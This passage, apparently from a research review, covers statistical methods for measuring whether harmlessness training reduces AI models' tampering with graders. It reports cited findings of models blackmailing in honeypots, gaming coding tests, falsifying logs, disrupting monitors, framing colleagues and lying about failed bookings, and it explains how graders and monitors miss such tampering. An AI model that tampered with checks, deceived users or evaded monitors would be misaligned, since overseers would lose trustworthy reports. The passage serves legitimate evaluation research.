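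Later training, which includes harmlessness training, can therefore create or remove a gap between judgement and action. The gap may differ between the two arms, and a chat test would then be misleading about one of them. The evidence is limited because the "actions" were letters picked from a menu. The models also reasoned before judging but had to act at once, and the gap narrowed when they were allowed to reason before acting.

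### Whether chat training reaches work with tools

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's chat-based harmlessness data had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but not for models that work with tools. They attributed the blackmail in honeypot tests to gaps in that training after considering two other explanations: that the harmlessness training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or that training for other abilities had spread bad habits. They rejected both because better safety data improved the models' behavior, and further reinforcement learning improved it more.

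That further training used only harmlessness environments, so it could not show whether training on coding or other skills spreads bad habits. For tampering, that possibility is more worrying.

Two of Kutasov and colleagues' own results complicate the claim that chat data falls short. First, the small set of advice conversations described earlier matched a far larger honeypot-like set, even though it contained only chat. They give the resulting misconduct rate as zero in their introduction, but their detailed results imply that it fell from 22% to about 1%.

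Most of the benefit depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no advice data at all. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only from 1% to 2%, which was within the margin of error. The answers came from chat with or without the rewriting, so their content, not the format, must explain the difference between 19% and 1%.

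This is good evidence that chat training can change what a model does with tools. But the advice data resembled the honeypots more than its format suggests. In many of the conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting around oversight, which is also the temptation in a honeypot. Ordinary harmlessness data lacks both that theme and such carefully written reasons.

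The second result concerns tool definitions, the descriptions of the tools a model can call. Kutasov and colleagues added definitions of tools that were useless for the request to chat environments for harmlessness training. The user's message stayed the same, and a user was always present. Models trained on a mixture that included these environments improved faster on the agentic honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misconduct substantial in the introduction, but in the detailed section they describe a small but significant gain in the rate of improvement and give no figure for it.

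The researchers added tools to the training chats, but they also made the system prompts longer and more varied, sometimes with a story about why helping would be acceptable. Either change could have produced the gain, so the result doesn't show that adding tools alone taught the models that their good conduct applies in agentic settings too. Training on four mixtures would separate the two effects: the original chats, the chats with tool definitions, the chats with varied system prompts, and the chats with both.

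Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, ran a simpler test of whether training on text carries over to tool use. They fine-tuned seven small open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls. After training, they gave each model a web-retrieval tool and new harmful requests, and counted how often it fetched the page it needed.

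In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, from starting rates of 70 to 90%, while the models still made 95 to 99% of the harmless calls. Of the other four, two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one made noticeably fewer harmless calls. If the researchers had counted only harmful calls, some of these four would have wrongly looked like successes.

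Nawal and colleagues trained each model once and had no placebo arm, so it is uncertain how large the reductions were. Still, training on written refusals can apparently carry over to tool use, which the context-bound account does not predict. The refusal-of-harm account easily predicts it, because the test changed the format but not the kind of request. Nobody asks a model to tamper with its score, so the result does not show whether such training would reduce tampering.

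### Alignment documents and an open reproduction

Two further studies compare several kinds of test on the same models. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers added a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning for a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, a second on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

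The documents clearly affected answers to multiple-choice questions about AI misconduct. The copy given documents about well-behaved AIs did best, and the copy given documents about badly behaved AIs did worst. These two copies scored about the same on five of the seven chat tests. The copy with the good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, while the copy with the bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. On the agentic tests, the average scores of all three copies were not significantly different. These tests included coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, such as tasks that required an unachievable running time.

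As the tests moved from chat to action, their subjects also moved further from the training data, so either change could explain why the effect seems to fade. The researchers' source had used some of the multiple-choice questions to generate the documents, and the effect was smaller even on a slightly more distant set based on a textbook. The labels "chat" and "agentic" are also loose, since the blackmail scenario counted as chat despite being adapted from an agentic honeypot. Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. For example, the copy with the good examples did best of the three on the test of falsifying logs and worst on the test of checking a long document.

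In their open reproduction, Golechha and colleagues at AISI trained models to game coding tasks and then tested them for wider misconduct. The differences between tests were even larger. These are the rates for the models that learned about the exploits from documents, with two training runs for each model size.

| Model | Chat questions from earlier work | Questions about the model's goals and values | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
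|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

One model misbehaved in 2.5% of answers on a chat test and in 65% of runs on the framing scenario. Testing it only with the chat questions would have missed most of its misconduct. These results don't establish a gap between chat and agentic behaviour, because Golechha and colleagues do not state whether the framing scenario gave the model tools or only asked for a written reply. The scenario also offers a specific victim and a specific way to misbehave, which general questions do not.

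The tests don't rank the models in the same order. The first Olmo 7B run framed a colleague most often of the four but interfered with the monitor least often. The published overall score doesn't show this difference. That run's score is 12.8%, the sum of its four rates divided by six, so the two tests the researchers discarded, including the cipher test, still seem to be counted as zeros.

Neither study tested harmlessness training. OpenAI deliberately left safety training out, and Golechha and colleagues studied the effects of learning to game. Both sets of results give reason to expect that one kind of test will be a poor guide to another, but they cannot show that harmlessness training works in chat and fails with tools. Khursheed and colleagues provide closer evidence, as their constitution questions reduced gaming on short text tasks but not on coding tasks.

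### Points and proportions

Even with all four rates in hand, the answer to "where did the training work better?" can depend on the arithmetic. Suppose harmlessness training has these effects:

| Test | Comparison arm | Safety-trained arm | Fall in points | Share of misconduct remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2% | 0.2% | 1.8 | 10% |
| Agentic | 20% | 10% | 10 | 50% |

The misconduct rate fell by more than five times as many percentage points in agentic work as in chat, but the training removed nine-tenths of the misconduct in chat and only half in agentic work. Proportions are usually more informative for comparing the training's effect in the two formats, because a rate that starts at 2% cannot fall by more than 2 points however well the training works.

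The 10% share remaining is unstable, though, because 0.2% of 1,000 runs is only two cases. One more case would make it 15%, and one fewer would make it 5%.

A third scale is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the misconduct rate. There is some reason to think that the effects of a test's features add up on this scale. When Jaipersaud and Creager wrapped their conflicts in a fictional story and had the model pick one of two answers, its log-odds of choosing harm fell by a roughly constant amount across conflicts. The same shift in log-odds produces different changes on the other two scales, depending on the starting rate. A shift of −1 takes a rate of 50% to 27% and a rate of 2% to about 0.75%, so the higher rate falls by more percentage points but the lower rate falls by a larger proportion.

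Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, and publish all four rates so that readers can apply a different one. Sometimes the scale doesn't affect the conclusion. For example, if the chat rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the agentic rate stays at 20%, the training had more effect in chat on any scale. The scale also doesn't affect which test shows the larger fall if both start from the same rate in the comparison arm, since the larger fall in percentage points is then also the larger proportional fall. Researchers can bring the starting rates closer together by making the chat dilemmas more tempting, again tuning them on a third model.

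### Detecting a difference between two effects

A statistically significant result in chat but not in agentic tasks does not show that the training's effects differ, though it is common to test each format separately and report that the training "worked in chat but not in agentic tasks" on this basis. Suppose the rate falls by 10 points in chat and 6 points in agentic tasks, each with a standard error of 4. Only the chat result is significant at the usual 5% level. But the difference between the two falls is 4 points with a standard error of about 5.7, which chance could easily produce.

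The difference is harder to measure because it combines the noise from four rates instead of two. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's outcome, and suppose for now that it is the same everywhere. With *N* runs split equally between two arms, the variance of one estimated effect is

σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*.

With *M* runs split equally among the four combinations of arm and format, the variance of the difference between the two effects is

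4 × σ²/(*M*/4) = 16σ²/*M*.

The two are equal when *M* = 4*N*. If 400 runs are enough to detect a ten-point fall in one format, detecting a ten-point difference between two falls takes about 1,600. The number of runs doubles once because there is a second format to test, and again because each format's effect must be measured more precisely, since the errors in the two estimates add up.

The difference in training's effect between chat and agentic tests will often be smaller than the effect itself. If training lowers misconduct by 10 points in one format and 5 in the other, researchers need to detect a difference of 5 points. Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the required runs again, to about 6,400.

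The factor of four is only approximate when the formats have different rates, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when *p* is near zero. In the example with chat rates of 2% and 0.2%, measuring the change in percentage points means the chat test adds little noise, and the crossed comparison needs only about 2.2 times the runs of the agentic test alone for the same precision. If the change is measured as a proportion, the chat test contributes about 98% of the variance with equal numbers of runs, because its estimate rests on so few cases. Most additional runs should then go to the chat test. For tampering, the agentic rate may be below 1%, so the rare cases that limit the comparison would come from the agentic test, which costs the most per run.

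## How many runs a comparison needs when tampering is rare

If tampering occurs in 0.1% of opportunities in the comparison arm, 1,000 runs with one opportunity each will produce one case on average. Halving the rate would lower that average to half a case, a difference no statistical method could reliably tell from chance.

### Power

An experiment's power is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. An experiment with 80% power to detect a halving will miss one true halving in five. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. For two arms with independent yes-or-no outcomes, it becomes the standard two-proportion formula:

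*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*b*(1 − *b*) + *s*(1 − *s*)] / (*b* − *s*)²

Here *n* is the number of runs in each arm, *b* is the base rate, and *s* is the lower rate researchers want to detect in the safety-trained arm. α is the chance of a false positive when the arms do not differ, β is the chance of missing a real drop from *b* to *s*, and power is 1 − β. Each *z* is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the stated share of a normal distribution. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The terms *b*(1 − *b*) and *s*(1 − *s*) are the variances of a single run's outcome in each arm.

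| Base rate | Rate after a halving | Runs per arm | Expected cases in the two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 40 and 20 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 9,400 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

When the base rate of tampering is 1% or less, researchers need about 70 cases to detect a halving of that rate. The lower the base rate, the more runs they need to collect those cases. At 0.01%, they would need about 470,000 runs per arm, so some researchers extrapolate from repeated sampling instead of counting cases.

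The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the base rate is 1%, detecting a three-quarters reduction takes about 1,700 runs per arm, while detecting a one-quarter reduction takes about 22,000. The character training described earlier may have cut gaming by only about a quarter, so a plan that assumes a halving could be optimistic.

Existing safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight of them to detect a halving of an assumed 1% rate. Power ranged from 15% for a set of 250 prompts to 59% for a set of 2,100, even with a one-sided test, which needs fewer runs than a two-sided one.

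When a result isn't significant, calculating power from the observed effect adds nothing to the p-value, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) notes. The paper instead reports the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the design had an 80% chance of detecting. With 1,000 runs per arm and a base rate of 1%, the minimum detectable effect is a fall to about 0.08%. The same experiment would detect a halving only about 18% of the time, so a null result would provide almost no evidence about whether the training had halved tampering.

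### Exact tests for small counts

The formula assumes that the difference between the two measured rates roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars based on this assumption are usually too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. When tampering is rare, even thousands of runs may not be enough, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of tampering cases. If tampering occurs in four runs of the comparison arm and none of the safety-trained arm, the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.046, which looks significant, but an exact test gives 0.125.

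The exact calculation is simple when both arms have the same number of runs. If the training has no effect, each case of tampering is equally likely to come from either arm. The chance that five cases all come from the comparison arm is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, so *p* = 2/32 = 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. With six cases against none, *p* = 2/64 = 0.031, which is significant. If the safety-trained arm has one case, the comparison arm needs eight for a significant result, and if it has two, the comparison arm needs ten. The earlier example of 8 cases against 4 has a p-value of 0.39.

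We can use the same rule to plan an experiment. Suppose that training eliminates tampering that otherwise occurs in 0.1% of runs. To show this, the comparison arm must have at least six cases of tampering. With 6,000 runs per arm, it would average six cases but would have six or more only 55% of the time. An 80% chance of at least six requires an average of 7.9 cases, or about 7,900 runs per arm.

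When tampering is rare, this coin-toss calculation is almost identical to Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for comparing two small counts. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test never understates the uncertainty but tends to overstate it. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the tampering rate with the exact test, researchers need about 8% more runs than the formula gives, or roughly 51,000 per arm at a base rate of 0.1%.

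They recommend a Bayesian comparison, which starts with a prior belief about each arm's rate and updates it with the data. With a prior that makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, five cases in the comparison arm and none in the other give a 98.4% probability that the comparison arm's true rate is higher. This probability is easier to interpret than a p-value. But nobody thinks a tampering rate of 60% is as likely as one of 0.1%, and with a handful of cases the choice of prior can affect the answer. Researchers who use this method should report the result under more than one prior.

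### Running the same scenario many times

All these figures assume independent runs. Writing a good honeypot is slow and running it again is easy, so researchers may run a small set of scenarios many times. Some scenarios will tempt a model more than others, which makes runs of the same scenario resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios. With *m* runs of each scenario, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

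total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For 100 scenarios run 100 times each with ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 runs give about as much precision as 1,700 independent runs.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

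When a behaviour is rare, even a correlation of 0.05 implies that a few scenarios account for nearly all the cases. For example, if a model tampers in 5% of runs on two scenarios out of 100 and never on the other 98, its overall rate is 0.1% and ρ is about 0.05. If 2% of all possible scenarios are like those two, a random set of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, in which case running the set a million times would not reveal any tampering.

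The correlation can be much higher than 0.05. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 for agents answering benchmark questions that require tools. At 0.30, the 10,000 runs above would give as precise an average as about 330 independent runs. These correlations are for correct answers, so the value for tampering could be quite different, and researchers would have to estimate it from a pilot study. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of runs, using more scenarios with fewer repeats always gives a more precise average. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, so the same precision would take about nine times as many questions.

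Giving both arms the same scenarios recovers some of the lost precision, because differences between scenarios then partly cancel. If training halves the tampering rate on every scenario, sharing scenarios removes four-fifths of the variance that comes from the choice of scenarios.

The analysis also has to account for the grouping of runs by scenario. Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of runs into an exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. One alternative is the sign-flip test, which *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes among its methods for comparing models. Researchers calculate the difference between the arms on each scenario, then find how often randomly reversing the signs of these differences would produce an average at least as far from zero. Scenarios where neither arm tampers don't affect the result. If the arms differ on only two scenarios,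 the smallest possible p-value is 2/2², or 0.5, even if those scenarios produced a hundred cases of tampering. Reaching the 5% level requires differences on at least six scenarios.

Reports should therefore state what they count as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has also completed only one trial.

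### One model or a training method

With enough runs, researchers can establish that one finished model tampers less than another, but this doesn't show that the training method caused the difference. Repeating the same training with a different random seed may produce a model with a different tampering rate, as happened with the two Olmo 7B models described earlier.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two kinds of reward, three times each, and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. With one reward, the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, yet one had the opposite sign. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards, so a comparison using one run of each could have made either reward look better.

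Effects on gaming can vary just as much between runs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the most effective variant of one training method lowered reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and gaming increased in roughly a fifth of them. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 11 training runs for an 80% chance of detecting even this large an average effect.

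Suppose a training method has no effect on tampering, and repeat trainings produce models whose true tampering rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Two of these models will differ by at least half a point about 38% of the time. Running each model tens of thousands of times would confirm that the difference is real, but researchers could easily credit it to the training method by mistake. To detect a true half-point effect with 80% power, they would need to train about ten models with the method and ten without it, even if they could measure each model's rate perfectly.

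*Shallow Beliefs* shows how to analyse repeat trainings by reducing each trained model to one score and counting how many ways of dividing the models into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With five models in one group and four in the other, there are 126 possible divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. One of the paper's main comparisons reached that value because the two groups' scores did not overlap. With three models per group, the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10, so this test can't give a significant result however large the effect. With four per group, the smallest is 0.029, so a significant result is possible.

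Training several models per arm is expensive, and not every decision requires it. A developer choosing between two finished models needs to know only which one tampers less. But a claim that harmlessness training reduces tampering is about the training method, so supporting it requires more than one model per arm.

### Grader errors

Someone or something also has to decide which runs contain tampering. Suppose that an automated grader catches 90% of tampering runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones. That would be an excellent grader for most purposes. These are the expected counts if training halves a true rate of 0.1%:

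| Per 100,000 runs | Comparison arm | Safety-trained arm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with tampering | 100 | 50 |
| Tampering runs flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Clean runs flagged | 500 | 500 |
| All flags | 590 | 545 |

About 85% of the comparison arm's flags are false, so halving the true tampering rate lowers the flag rate by only about 8%. To detect that fall from the flags alone, researchers would need about 440,000 runs per arm, compared with 47,000 if the grader made no mistakes.

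A standard correction recovers the true rate from the flag rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it as

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

With the figures above, this is (0.59% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the grader's error rates, which researchers estimate from human-labelled examples.

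When tampering is rare, that uncertainty can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If researchers believed the false-positive rate was 0.4% when it was actually 0.5%, the corrected tampering rate would be 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, they would need people to check nearly 500,000 clean runs. Actual calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked a GPT-5.4 classifier on 164 examples, of which 94 were true negatives. The classifier got 91 of those right, so its false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

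When two arms are compared, false flags cancel out of the difference on average only if the grader makes them equally often in both. A safety-trained model might discuss the grader's flaws more openly, and a careless grader could mistake the discussion for tampering. If the false-positive rate was 0.6% in the safety-trained arm and 0.5% in the comparison arm, the safety-trained arm would get more flags (0.64% against 0.59%) even though it tampered half as often. The share of tampering cases missed can also differ between arms, as it did with the weakest monitor in the constitution experiment.

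Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can happen with real graders. On biology questions, one grader was much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another, and applying a single correction to two models could yield a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model by subtracting its false-positive rate from its true-positive rate. A good score on that measure isn't enough when tampering is rare. The grader in the table scores 0.895 out of 1, but most of its flags are wrong.

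The wording of the grader's instructions can also cause errors. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and gave it to several models that grade agents' conduct. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the grader's normal inconsistency. They deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary runs. However, between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. Both arms should therefore use the same grader with identical instructions.

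### Human review

Having people read every flagged run is better than correcting the flag rate. In the example above, 52,000 runs per arm would produce about 590 flags in total. Reviewers would reject the false ones and confirm about 47 cases in the comparison arm and 23 in the safety-trained arm, which is enough to detect the halving with 80% power under the two-proportion formula. Reading 590 transcripts would save almost 400,000 runs per arm. The reviewers shouldn't know which arm a transcript came from, and at least two should judge the unclear cases independently.

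Reviewing flags doesn't reveal the cases that the grader missed. With a true rate of 0.1% and a tenth of cases missed, only about one unflagged run in 10,000 contains tampering, so reading a random sample of unflagged runs would be almost useless. Researchers can instead give the grader transcripts with known tampering, written in the style of each arm, and measure how many it catches. If it catches a smaller share in one arm, directly comparing the number of confirmed cases between arms will be misleading.

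Fixed rules, such as flagging any run that modifies a test file, produce fewer false alarms than a model's judgement. *Hodoscope* (2026) uses strict rules like these to measure how much of a collection of agents' actions a person must read before finding the first confirmed case, but notes that rigid rules can miss earlier misbehaviour. For example, a rule that compares the grader with a sealed copy will detect an edit to the grader but not a falsified log elsewhere. Using both rules and a model to select transcripts for review should detect more tampering, but requires more reading.

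### Stopping early

Researchers will want to look at the results before finishing 50,000 runs per arm, and to stop if the answer seems clear. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that people routinely stop model evaluations early, and that ordinary tests are invalid when the decision to stop depends on the data. If researchers apply a 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false positive is about 14%.

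Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains one family of these tests by describing a bettor who wagers against the hypothesis of no effect. The game is fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence of an effect.

For tampering, both arms run at the same pace and the bettor starts with a stake of 1. Each confirmed case multiplies the stake by 4/3 if it comes from the comparison arm and by 2/3 if it comes from the safety-trained arm. Each factor is the probability that a case comes from that arm if training halves the tampering rate (2/3 for the comparison arm, 1/3 for the safety-trained arm), divided by the probability if training has no effect (1/2 for either arm). If training has no effect, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, no matter how often researchers look. A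 two-sided 5% test allows the same 2.5% chance of falsely finding a reduction. Researchers can also give up if the stake falls to 0.2, with at most a 20% chance of missing a true halving.

| True effect, from a base rate of 0.1% | Average runs per arm before stopping |
|---|---|
| Training abolishes tampering | 13,000 |
| Training halves it | 34,000 |
| Training has no effect | 14,000 |

An exact test with a fixed number of runs would take about 51,000 in every case. The sequential test has two drawbacks: some experiments will run much longer than average, and an experiment designed only to detect abolition would need only 7,900 runs per arm. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a bet of this kind, without the lower limit, is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test. It contrasts such bets with the adaptive designs common in clinical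 trials, which use the full allowance for false positives but are less flexible about when to continue. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that the savings in evaluation time and samples often outweigh the extra computation that repeated checks require.

The bets must also be on independent results. Treating ten cases from repeated runs of one scenario as ten bets will make the evidence look much stronger than it is. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles related results by placing one bet on each independent group, which here would mean one bet per scenario.

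### Fixing the analysis in advance

Even with a valid test, researchers can get a misleading result if they choose what to test after seeing the data. They might choose whether to count attempted tampering, drop an awkward scenario, or exclude runs in which a tool failed. Kaur recommends publicly registering, before the evaluation, the categories of harm, the smallest rates to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. For a tampering comparison, the registered plan should also define what counts as an opportunity to tamper, specify how to count refusals, and fix the grader's instructions and the stopping rule.

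The plan should name one main outcome, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. If researchers run 20 independent tests and training has no effect on any of the outcomes, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. When Chandrahas corrected for this in a published ranking of nine language models, counting all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant, although the benchmark had 14,042 questions. The correction matters more when counts are small. If researchers test five outcomes and correct for all of them, the smallest p-value has to be below 1%, so they would need eight cases of tampering against none, rather than six.

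## Estimating rates too low to count directly

At a base rate of 0.1%, detecting a halving by direct counting takes about 47,000 runs per arm, and almost all of those runs show no tampering. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so even a run without tampering contains information about how likely the model was to tamper. Some methods use these probabilities to estimate the rate. Others make the rare behaviour common and then correct the estimate for that change. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on behaviour other than tampering, so we have to judge from how they work whether they could compare two training arms.

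### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response to that prompt shows the behaviour. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the paper forecasts how high the highest probability will be once a model has received far more prompts than anyone tested.

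They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores, note what share of all the prompts scored at least as high as each one, and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in *n* should exceed, even when *n* is much larger than the number of prompts tested. The formula *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts that score back into a probability.

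The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share of scores above a threshold falls in a straight line at high thresholds.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of this table. For simplicity, the line passes through two points instead of ten.

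| Share of prompts at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

The score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in prompts. Hardly any prompt in the test produced the behaviour more than once in 10,000 tries, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce it about once in 60 tries.

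### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all models and test sizes. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores did so 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of over 1,000 on average.

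The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. A forecast from 1,000 tampering honeypots would therefore apply to 100,000 more honeypots of the same kind, but not to ordinary coding work, particularly if the model recognises honeypots as tests.

Most of these forecasts also took little compute, because they used the probability of one particular sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. The probability of tampering is harder to calculate because it is a sum over all the ways a model could tamper. A model may reason for pages and open several files before altering the grader, which it can do in many different ways.

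The alternative is to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually taking 100 replies to each prompt, and their forecasts were still fairly accurate. But running 1,000 honeypots 100 times each would take 100,000 agentic runs per arm, more than twice as many as are needed for direct counting at a base rate of 0.1%. Most honeypots would also produce no tampering in 100 runs, and the score is undefined for an estimate of zero.

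### Using the forecasts to compare arms

Halving the tampering rate changes it by 0.3 orders of magnitude, much less than the average forecast error of 1.7. Some of the error may cancel if both arms face the same prompts, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. Their nearest experiment used forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more dangerous prompt on a fixed budget. These choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, 79% of the choices were correct. With that accuracy, forecasts might show that training had nearly eliminated a behaviour, but they would be a poor way to detect a halving.

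They also forecast a maximum, while the tampering rate is an average. Harmlessness training could halve tampering on almost every honeypot and leave the worst one unchanged. Jones and colleagues also forecast a quantity closer to the average, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts produces the behaviour when the model replies once to each. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error of this forecast was still about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

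The elicitation probabilities may be more useful without the extrapolation. Researchers could stop a run just after the model has opened the grader and calculate, for both arms, the probability that the next command is a particular edit. They could then detect a fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million without any sampling. However, training may change how a model words its commands, which would lower the probability of one exact edit without making tampering any rarer. And if a model reasons before it acts, the probability depends on the reasoning, so researchers would have to average over many samples of it.

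### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers sample from a second model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often than the target model they want to measure. They weight each case of misbehaviour by the probability of that output under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. The sum of the weights divided by the number of runs estimates the target model's rate.

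Suppose a model edits the tests in 0.08% of runs and falsifies the score log in another 0.02%, so its true tampering rate is 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 runs would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. Now suppose a proposal edits the tests in 40% of runs and falsifies the log in another 10%. The weight is 0.0008/0.4 = 0.002 for a run with edited tests and 0.0002/0.1 = 0.002 for a run with a falsified log. About 500 of 1,000 runs from the proposal contain tampering, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.1%. Its standard error is about 3% of the estimate, which direct counting would need a million runs to match.

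The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the proposal edits the tests in 50% of runs but falsifies the log in only 1 in 100,000. About 99% of 1,000-run samples will contain no falsified log and will give an estimate of about 0.08%. In the other 1%, a single falsified log with a weight of 20 will raise the estimate to about 2.1%. The estimates are right on average, but nearly all of them are too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that the observed weights can look stable even when it occurs.

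Under-coverage could produce a false result when comparing arms. Suppose that harmlessness training leaves the total at 0.1% but changes the method, so that the model now edits the tests in 0.01% of runs and falsifies the log in 0.09%. With the same proposal, the estimate would usually fall from 0.08% to 0.01%. Such a switch is realistic, since the booking assistant described earlier stopped lying about failed bookings and started steering users away from booking. It would be safer to build one proposal from each arm and sample from an equal mixture of the two. The same samples could then be used for both arms, with different weights.

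Importance sampling doesn't remove the grader's errors either. In the first example, a run without tampering has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so wrongly flagging one counts as much as 1,000 real cases. People should read every flagged run that has a large weight.

### What researchers have achieved with it

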